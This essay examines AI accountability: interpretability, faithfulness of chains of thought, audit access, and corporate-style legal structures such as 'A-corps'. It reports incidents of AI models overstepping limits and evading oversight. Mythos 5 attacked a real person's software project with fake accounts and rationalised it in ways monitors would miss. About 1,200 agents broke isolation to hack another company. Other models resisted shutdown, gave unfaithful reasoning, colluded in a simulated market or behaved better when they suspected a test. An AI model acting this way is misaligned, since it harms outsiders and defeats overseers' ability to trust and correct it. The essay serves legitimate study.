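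English history gives this argument some support. After 1688 the Crown put up with Parliament's control over taxes and borrowing because it needed money for its wars. A king who owned a machine that produced unlimited money would have had little reason to bargain with Parliament.

Oil is the nearest thing to a machine that lets a government do without its people's taxes, and the evidence about its effect on democracy is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one. A government that stops depending on its people's taxes may therefore go on serving them, at least if its institutions are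 already strong. But an oil-rich government still needs people to work as police officers, teachers and civil servants.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats the problem as one of bargaining. Suppose a factory owner makes £100,000 a week with the local workers and would make £40,000 without them. The workers add £60,000, so they can demand a share of that. If new machines raise what the owner could make without them to £95,000, only £5,000 is left to bargain over, and if the machines can do everything, nothing is left. The paper proves that, in its model, the gains from trading with humans similarly fall to zero as an AI system stops depending on them. It mentions the horses and mules of the US, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

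According to the paper, AI could make the world so rich that supporting everyone would cost very little, but people will always need some land, food and energy, and an AI system might have other uses for those resources.

People also have protections that horses lacked, because they can own property, vote and go to court. The paper accepts that people would stay better off if the laws still bound AI systems after people lost their bargaining power. Legal obligations can outlast the need that created them. The Dutch authority that pays interest on the 1648 bond has nothing to gain from Yale's library. But it owes the library only about €11 a year, and a court could make it pay. Supporting a whole population that contributes nothing to the economy would test the law much more severely.

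*How to Count AIs* is more hopeful. It argues that governments could tax the wealth that AI produces and redistribute it, and that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. That is legally true, but an election changes nothing unless somebody implements the result. If AI systems do most of the work of government, voters will depend on those systems, or on whoever controls them, to carry out new policies.

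### Would people accept it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. He says they consider only feedback that worsens the loss of human influence, and leave out feedback that would slow it. English textile workers, for example, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI and won limits on how studios could use it. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly, because Europe, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

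He is right that people rarely accept such changes quietly, but his examples partly support the argument he is criticising. By his own account, the machine-breakers' direct impact was short-lived. The writers had bargaining power because the studios still needed scripts. People whose work nobody needs could still protest, vote or riot, but they could not put pressure on an employer by striking.

Jedlička's point about timing is more persuasive. He thinks the greatest disruption may come from people's expectations of advanced AI, before the technology arrives. If so, people could demand protection while organisations still depend on them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online forum post, similarly argues that a gradual danger gives people time to understand it and respond. But people may also get used to the danger in that time. NASA had years to study the damaged seals on its shuttles,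 and each safe return made the damage look more normal.

Runciman writes that states and corporations have so far been unable "to escape entirely from their human origins and make-up", and worries that thinking machines may change this. He asks what would happen if states, companies and AI systems began to cooperate with one another without taking human beings into account.

Suppose a government replaced the officials in its benefits agency with AI systems that decide every claim, leaving only a minister and a few technicians. The minister could order the systems to reject valid claims, and hardly anyone would be left in the agency to object, resign or warn a journalist. A court could still declare the order unlawful, as the Supreme Court did when President Truman took over the steel mills. But the ruling would have no effect unless the minister complied or the AI systems followed the court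 instead.

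## Is an AI system easier to see into than an organisation?

For an investigator with full access, an AI system is in most respects easier to examine than an organisation, although it is still much easier to find out what the system did than why. If a benefits agency run by AI systems rejected a man's claim, a court could order the agency to hand over everything the systems read and wrote while considering it, then have experts run the claim again with a different income or address. Inquiries into human organisations never have that much to work with. But most people do not have full access to an AI system, because the company that owns it decides who can look inside.

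### Logs and minutes

Whoever writes the minutes of a meeting may leave out whatever seems unimportant or embarrassing. Even the Federal Reserve's transcripts do not include what Alan Greenspan told the governors when he visited them before each meeting. Software can log an AI agent's work as it happens, including every document the agent opens and every message it sends. An agent that can act only through logged channels cannot have an unrecorded conversation.

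But there can be far too many logs for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases where its models had got into other people's computer systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Staff later found some transcripts that the search had missed when they were gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier.

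Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Spending one minute on each would take a person roughly 4,000 years of full-time work. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Nobody could search a government's paper files so thoroughly. But outsiders have to trust both the company and the model, which may share blind spots with the models it was checking.

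### Activations and private thoughts

An inquiry cannot observe a minister's thoughts, but whoever runs an AI model can record its activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce as it works. People can't understand these numbers just by reading them, so interpretability researchers try to find out what they represent and which of them affect the model's answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity representing Texas between the activity for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model identified the state first. A minister who says she thought first about the cost cannot offer comparable evidence.

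The same researchers also found that the model's explanation of its own working could be false. To add 36 and 59, it used one pathway to estimate the size of the total and another to work out the last digit. When they asked how it had reached 95, its explanation was that it had added the 6 and the 9 and carried the 1, which it had presumably learned from people's written explanations of sums. Organisations also come up with reasons afterwards. The researchers were able to find the method the model had used, but a history department that explains a decision afterwards may never have had a shared reason for anyone to find.

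Tracing a long decision is much harder. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to study a simplified stand-in for the model, which left some of the model's activity unexplained. Understanding how the model handled even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours, and an agent that works on a task all day may make thousands of choices.

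### Written reasoning and testimony

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what developers call a chain of thought. This ought to be better evidence than a witness's testimony at an inquiry, because the model writes it before anyone knows how its decision will turn out, while the witness usually speaks years later, knowing the outcome and often with a career to protect.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once alone and once with a hint about the answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thought it was A. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so an accurate account of the model's reasoning would mention it. The researchers also allowed for switches by chance.

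Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39 per cent. In the other 61 per cent, an auditor reading R1's reasoning would find an ordinary-looking argument that did not mention the hint. The accounts that omitted the hint were longer on average, so saving space does not explain the omissions.

A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing when a task was too difficult to complete without written working. Written reasoning is therefore probably better for catching a complicated plot than a simple bias.

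Another experiment came closer to the way organisations justify decisions they have already made. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, and separately asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both questions and argued plausibly for each answer. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself like this on 13 per cent of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04 per cent when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model had failed to mention three-quarters of the hints in the earlier experiment, so there is no single figure for how often a model's stated reasons are the real ones.

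Newer models will not necessarily be easier to check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Running a decision again

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing models on a computer security exercise with access to the real internet when some of them began acting against people unconnected to the exercise. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team first noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and used fake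 accounts to press that person to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

The model had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it attacked only because it mistook real people for simulated ones, correcting the mistake should have stopped it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by replaying the decision. On long tasks, a model regularly summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue on a simulated internet, where it could not reach anyone, or asked it directly about the attack.

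With about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. It did not usually stop until the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So the model's ignorance of the facts does not explain the attack, although a reader of the original log might well have accepted that excuse. The investigators of Robodebt faced a similar question about two officials who believed the scheme needed no change in the law. They could judge whether the officials were sincere, but could not find out what the officials would have done if they had believed a change was needed.

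The replay also showed that the model's answers to direct questions were a poor predictor of what it did. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would hurt real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 clearly bad arguments that models gave about whether the target was real. One was that the project's owner must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. All the bad arguments they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of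 ability probably doesn't explain them.

Arguments of this kind can also mislead whoever is monitoring the model. After a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. The Ombudsman who cleared Robodebt in 2017 likewise relied on an explanation from the officials he was investigating.

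The replay did not establish why the model reasoned this way. The researchers suspect that its training rewarded it too strongly for finishing tasks, but they did not know enough about the training to test this. They also had no independent way to check whether the model's written reasoning was accurate. The model may have kept treating the target as simulated while it worked, even though it gave the right answer when asked.

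Some models also realised that the internet in the replay was simulated. The researchers left out the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it noticed this so often. In a second experiment, which used 100 invented security exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in only 0.3 per cent. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour. They may be safer, or they may behave better only when they suspect a test, as a restaurant might clean its kitchen only when it recognises the inspector.

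Researchers can do something similar with an organisation's routine decisions. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented job applications to 108 large American companies and varied the applicants' names. They reported in 2022 that employers were about two percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. That is good evidence of how a company treats applicants in general, even if its managers sincerely deny discriminating. But the method needs thousands of similar decisions, so researchers can't use it to study a one-off decision such as NASA's decision to launch Challenger.

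### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

When a judge refuses bail because the defendant might flee, nobody asks for an account of the judge's brain activity. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that many people hold AI to an unrealistically high standard by comparison. They pointed out that human decisions are also opaque, because people are often unaware of what influences them. They thought AI systems should explain their decisions as people do, by giving the considerations behind them, and that a full account of the systems' inner workings was usually unnecessary.

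A psychology experiment published in 2005 supports their view of people. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. The volunteers noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Jocelyn Maclure, a Canadian philosopher, replied in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021) that it is a mistake to compare an AI system with a single human mind. Judges work in institutions that make up for some weaknesses of individual minds. Lawyers argue with them in open court, for example, and an appeal court can reverse their decisions. Maclure therefore wanted the law to require any organisation that automates important decisions to be able to explain and justify those decisions. Mario Günther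 and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes right, and that algorithms in areas such as automated transport may need to be more transparent than people.

Maclure is right that an institution is the better comparison, but institutions also fail to explain themselves. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Tidewater* although a majority of its justices rejected each argument for it. The weakness in Zerilli's position is that a stated reason is useful only if it helps people predict how the decision-maker will act. A lawyer can quote a judge's reasons in the next case and expect them to count. Anyone who relied on Mythos 5's statement that an attack would hurt a real person would have wrongly expected the system to stop.

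It would be fairer to judge people, organisations and AI systems alike by whether their stated reasons predict what they do when the facts change. AI systems are much easier to test this way, so it is reasonable to demand more testing of them, especially as one flawed model may make decisions for thousands of institutions at once. But that does not justify banning every system that nobody can fully explain. If a program found more cancers than radiologists did in fair trials, patients would suffer from a rule that kept it out of hospitals until researchers could trace each diagnosis.

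### The companies that own the systems

AISI's researchers could not explain Mythos 5's behaviour partly because Anthropic holds the details of how it trained the model. They could read the model's complete reasoning only because they had special access. To learn why a model is the way it is, an investigator eventually has to ask about the company that trained it, and that company has meetings, memos and secrets, as other companies do.

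METR examined Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

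Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what was holding the research back. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help other developers speed up their own work. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on missing evidence.

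Anthropic's reason is credible because publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the danger METR was trying to measure. But the same information is valuable to competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also defended the redactions on commercial grounds and acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic had a say in what to black out, as the British MPs did with their expenses, and an outsider cannot tell whether a particular deletion protects the public or the company's lead.

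The public still learned something from METR's access that it would not otherwise have known. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in July was low, but concluded that they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

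Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this kind of access as a substitute for publishing everything. Outside experts see the confidential material and tell the public what they conclude. Financial audits work similarly, since shareholders rarely see the invoices. But auditors apply published accounting rules, and there are no agreed standards for judging whether an AI system might escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people cannot develop such standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Other researchers can't improve on METR's methods if they can't see what METR applied them to.

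Anthropic also had some control over what METR could investigate. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect how much access companies give it in future.

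## Which arrangements for AI have been modelled on the corporation?

A customer can sue a company without finding out how it reached its decision, because the law defines what counts as the company's act and who pays for the damage. Several writers want to treat AI systems similarly, and their proposals range from licensing the systems to letting them run companies. Critics reply that treating an AI system like a company would mainly protect the people who built it.

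### A licence that depends on responsibility

List would allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings, such as medicine and war, only if the systems or their legal representatives are fit to be held responsible. He judges fitness by the same conditions he applies to companies: moral agency, knowledge and control.

A driverless car might have to choose between hitting a child and swerving into the mirror of a parked car. Its makers cannot anticipate every such situation, so List thinks the car needs some capacity for moral judgment. They could write moral rules into its software, or train it on thousands of traffic situations paired with the right response. Rules are very hard to write, and training can cover situations that the people writing them did not foresee. But it is easier to check rules before the car goes on sale than to verify what the car has learned from training.

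Regulators would struggle to tell whether a system had passed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project even though it could say that doing so would harm a real person, so an ethics exam would not have revealed the problem.

If a system cannot meet the conditions, List would let it operate only if a legal representative takes full responsibility, backed where necessary by assets or insurance. One way to do this is to make the owner or operator strictly liable. List wants to prevent people from escaping liability just because "the algorithm did it".

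Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, thinks it is too demanding to require machines to be moral. Even the best health systems misdiagnose some patients and injure others. A program that made fewer mistakes could save many lives without knowing right from wrong, and regulators could withdraw it if its performance declined. This is a good objection, although List's rule would still allow the program if somebody agreed to take responsibility for it.

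Da Silva also objects to making one person fully liable, because that is unfair if nobody is fully responsible for the harm. It may also be unclear who that person should be. The people who run a company have agreed to answer for it, but a diagnostic program can keep learning after its makers have sold it, and the hospital that bought it may not notice every change. Da Silva suggests that no-fault insurance could compensate injured patients without blaming anybody.

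Making a company pay for harm that was not its fault is less unfair than it sounds. Liability for a flood does not imply that a reservoir company is guilty of anything, and a company that profits from a diagnostic program can include the cost of compensation in its price. No-fault insurance would give makers less reason to test their products if careful and careless ones paid the same premium, so the insurer would have to charge more to those with bad records.

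### A company run by AI agents

List's rule works only if a court can tell which system caused the harm. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* that this will often be very difficult, because an AI agent can copy itself, hand work to other companies' models and disappear when the job is finished. They think the law must be able to identify the person who sent the agent, and also to deter the agent itself, because its owner often could not have predicted or prevented what it did. Similarly, a supermarket cannot stop every employee who might attack a customer, so employees face legal penalties as well.

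To deter the right agent, a court must know which copies of an AI model share goals. Arbel and colleagues compare the copies to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for her sister and the courts always mistake her for Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes will not deter Betty. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes, and the courts have to treat the two as one. It is unclear which case fits the copies of an AI model. In tests by Palisade Research, some models more often resisted shutdown when told that no other copy existed.

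Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people own and AI agents run. It would work like this:

1. The owners put their names on a register, and the A-corp becomes a legal person.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key. It uses the key to sign whatever the A-corp does, and anyone can check the signature against the register in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks that a bank's website is genuine.
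3. The manager can give other agents tokens with narrower powers. One agent might be able to read emails but not send money, and another to spend up to $100.
4. Anything an agent does with a valid signature counts as the A-corp's act. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee was acting outside the job, but an A-corp has no such defence.
5. If the A-corp causes harm, a court can take its assets. The owners normally have limited liability, as shareholders do.

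Arbel and colleagues expect the agents to sort themselves, so nobody outside the A-corp has to work out which agents share a goal. Every agent needs money and computing power, whatever its goal. Suppose a copy of Claude manages an A-corp and is trying to book its user a flight to Istanbul, while another copy is trying to send the user to Copenhagen. The manager will not give the second copy control of the money, but might let it book a car to the airport. It will share its full powers only with agents it trusts to pursue the same goal.

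Some managers will trust the wrong agents, and their A-corps will waste money, run out of computing power and stop operating. Over time, the survivors should be A-corps that pursue a consistent set of goals, whatever mixture of agents they contain. A court could influence these A-corps by threatening their assets, even if none of the agents inside them cared about the law.

This is plausible but so far only a prediction. Badly controlled companies can last for years, and Enron was one of the largest in America before it collapsed. An AI agent could do a lot of damage in much less time. Even an A-corp with consistent goals would break the law whenever it expected to gain more than it lost.

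### The borrowed network

Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to look for nearby networks, which they do using a mapping service called MeshBoost. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the version of Claude that approved the connection.

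If an A-corp had done the work, each agent would have carried a token. The small agents' tokens might have let them look at nearby networks but not join them. Investigators could follow the signature on the approval back to whoever issued the token, and from there to the A-corp and its owner, without having to decide whether seventeen copies were one agent or seventeen. If the signature belonged to an A-corp run by MeshBoost, they would know to look there instead.

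Making sure that the contractor gets its money is harder. If the contractor spends $150,000 checking its systems and the A-corp owns only $20,000, the contractor is still $130,000 short. Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts, for example if the owners gave it far too little money for the work it did or used it to hide a fraud. But a householder who only tapped "Yes" on a phone has probably done nothing wrong.

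The amount of money in the A-corp also affects how careful its manager will be. Suppose using the contractor's network saves the A-corp $100 and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will find out. With $20,000 at stake, the expected loss is $200, so the manager should refuse. With $5,000 at stake, the expected loss is $50, so the manager does better to take the risk. A-corps would therefore need minimum assets or insurance, much as drivers need insurance.

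The signatures are also useful only if somebody asks for them. A bank can refuse an unsigned payment, but a router with a default password will let in anyone who types it. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary use would not be enough, partly because the victim of an accident never chose to deal with the agent that caused it. They would eventually require agents that act in public to work through A-corps, and businesses to check the signatures. These rules could cover most ordinary trade, but an agent that knows it is breaking into a network has good reason not to sign.

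### Deception and loss of control

A deceptive AI system might run an A-corp honestly for years and turn against people once it was rich enough. Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would want resources with or without an A-corp, and that an A-corp would at least keep them where courts could see and confiscate them. It would also give the system a lawful way to pursue its goals, and so more to lose by turning against people. They expect other A-corps that benefit from trade to help stop any that threatened that trade.

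An incident in July 2026 shows that confiscating an AI agent's money will not always stop it. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recounts that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to learn about the evaluation. The agents did not need property, because they ran on computers that somebody else paid for, and many helped one another to break the rules. Arbel and colleagues could answer that these agents had no assets to lose, so the incident is not a fair test of their proposal.

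Another worry is that successful A-corps would come to own much of the economy and leave people with little influence. Arbel and colleagues reply that if AI replaces a large part of human work, the profits may go to the few companies that own the technology if there are no A-corps. Voters could also tax A-corps, ban AI from critical industries, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

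Human ownership also offers some protection. If the AI manager's aims diverged from the owner's, the owner could take out the money and close the company, though an owner might be reluctant to close a profitable one. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner might instead pay the AI agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals. The agents would then gradually gain influence because it suited their owners, which is close to what critics such as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

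### Penalties that do not depend on trust

An A-corp needs agents that respond to the threat of losing money. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governing AI agents mainly through such threats, without trying to find out what the agents want. They argue that training cannot guarantee that a system has the goals its developers intended. In one experiment, an AI system learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and still ran to the right. Agents that behave well alone can also behave badly together, as companies do when they fix prices.

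Pierucci and colleagues therefore want a public set of rules that states what agents may do, how they will be monitored, and what happens if they break a rule. The agents don't have to agree with the rules, as long as obeying them is more profitable. A penalty should work when its size, S, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, p, is at least as large as the extra profit from breaking the rule, Δπ (pS ≥ Δπ).

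Suppose two firms both sell tea and coffee. The first makes a unit of tea for $40 and a unit of coffee for $50, and the second firm's costs are the reverse. The price of each product is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it on sale. If the firms compete, each produces about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other. Prices settle at about $63, and each firm makes a profit of about $1,444 a round. If they divide the market, so that each sells only the product it makes more cheaply, each produces 60 units, prices rise to $70 and each firm's profit rises to $1,800.

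A fine of 35 per cent of the round's profit would cost a colluding firm $630, which is enough to deter collusion if the firm is certain to pay. If the firm has only a one in three chance of paying, the expected cost is $210, and it does better to collude. A fine of 75 per cent would still deter it at those odds, because the expected cost would be $450.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper with the same main title, tried this on AI models in a simulated market of that kind. They used small models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, pairing some with a copy of themselves and others with a rival's model. The models chose how much to produce in each round and could see past prices, quantities and profits, but could not communicate with each other. One version had no rules about collusion. In another, each model's instructions contained a written ban. In the third,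 a simple program checked for signs of collusion and punished it, first with a warning, then with fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of the round's profit, and as a last resort with suspension from the market. A model could earn credits towards a smaller fine by competing properly again.

The researchers ran each version 90 times:

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
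| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. Deterrence from the start does not fully explain this reduction, because the program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one penalty. The fall in profits may partly reflect the fines, so it does not measure how much customers would have saved.

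This is good evidence that some AI models change their behaviour when misconduct is penalised, but poor evidence about how well fines would work outside a simulation. The program had data on every quantity the firms produced, whereas most frauds by large companies probably go undetected. It also checked for much the same patterns that the researchers later used to measure collusion, so a more capable model might learn to collude in a way that neither the program nor the researchers would detect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also that a market with two firms leaves out much of real business.

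Törnberg is more cautious about copying human institutions. People care about their reputations partly because they cannot easily become somebody else, but an operator can replace a disgraced agent with a fresh copy. He therefore thinks accountability has to rest on an identifiable person or organisation, supported by records of what each agent did. He also proposes testing rules by giving different ones to matched groups of AI agents. He suggests one test using a scientific journal in which operators must earn credits by reviewing papers before their agents can submit any.

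### Could a company hide behind its machine?

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused his claim because its policy did not allow refunds after the trip. When he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. In February 2024 it ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

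The chatbot had no money, so Moffatt would have received nothing if the tribunal had held it responsible instead of the airline. Chesterman makes the same objection to legal personhood for AI in general. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim from the car, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. He thinks most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none should do so for now.

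In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots could eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission did not take it up. In 2020 the Parliament wrote that any reform should start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality. The European Union instead extended its product liability rules to software in 2024, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer.

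List thinks critics of electronic persons overlook that a company's legal personhood does not excuse a director who knowingly breaks the law. An AI system's legal personhood need not excuse its maker either. He thinks AI systems should have legal personhood only if this would serve people and other beings that matter in their own right, and in 2021 he suspected that it would not yet do so. His reply to the critics is correct in principle, but limited liability already protects many company owners, and a manufacturer would have an obvious reason to want the same protection.

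The A-corp avoids part of this problem because it has registered owners and can hold assets. Chesterman would rather strengthen existing rules, by making software traceable and requiring money to be available for victims, but he accepts that companies could be set up for AI systems if necessary, provided that any limit on liability was transparent. He also mentions that some scholars have looked to Roman law for a model. A Roman master could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*, and people who dealt with the slave could claim against the master up to the value of that fund. The slave was not a legal person, so the law can back an agent's promises with money without giving the agent any rights.

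Some American states have passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Both laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment. They might not prevent an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company and not the AI that ran it. Ordinary company law could be more of an obstacle. Delaware, for example, requires a company's directors to be human. Wyoming and Tennessee, however, already recognise some organisations that govern themselves through software.

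In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. He wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight.

A draft American law, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The defence contractor with the $150,000 bill could then probably claim from the model's developer, however little the householder's A-corp owned. The developer could afford to pay, and could retrain the model to prevent a repeat. Da Silva might still think this unfair if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. The contractor would also have to establish whose model had approved the connection, which is difficult without something like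 the A-corp's signatures.
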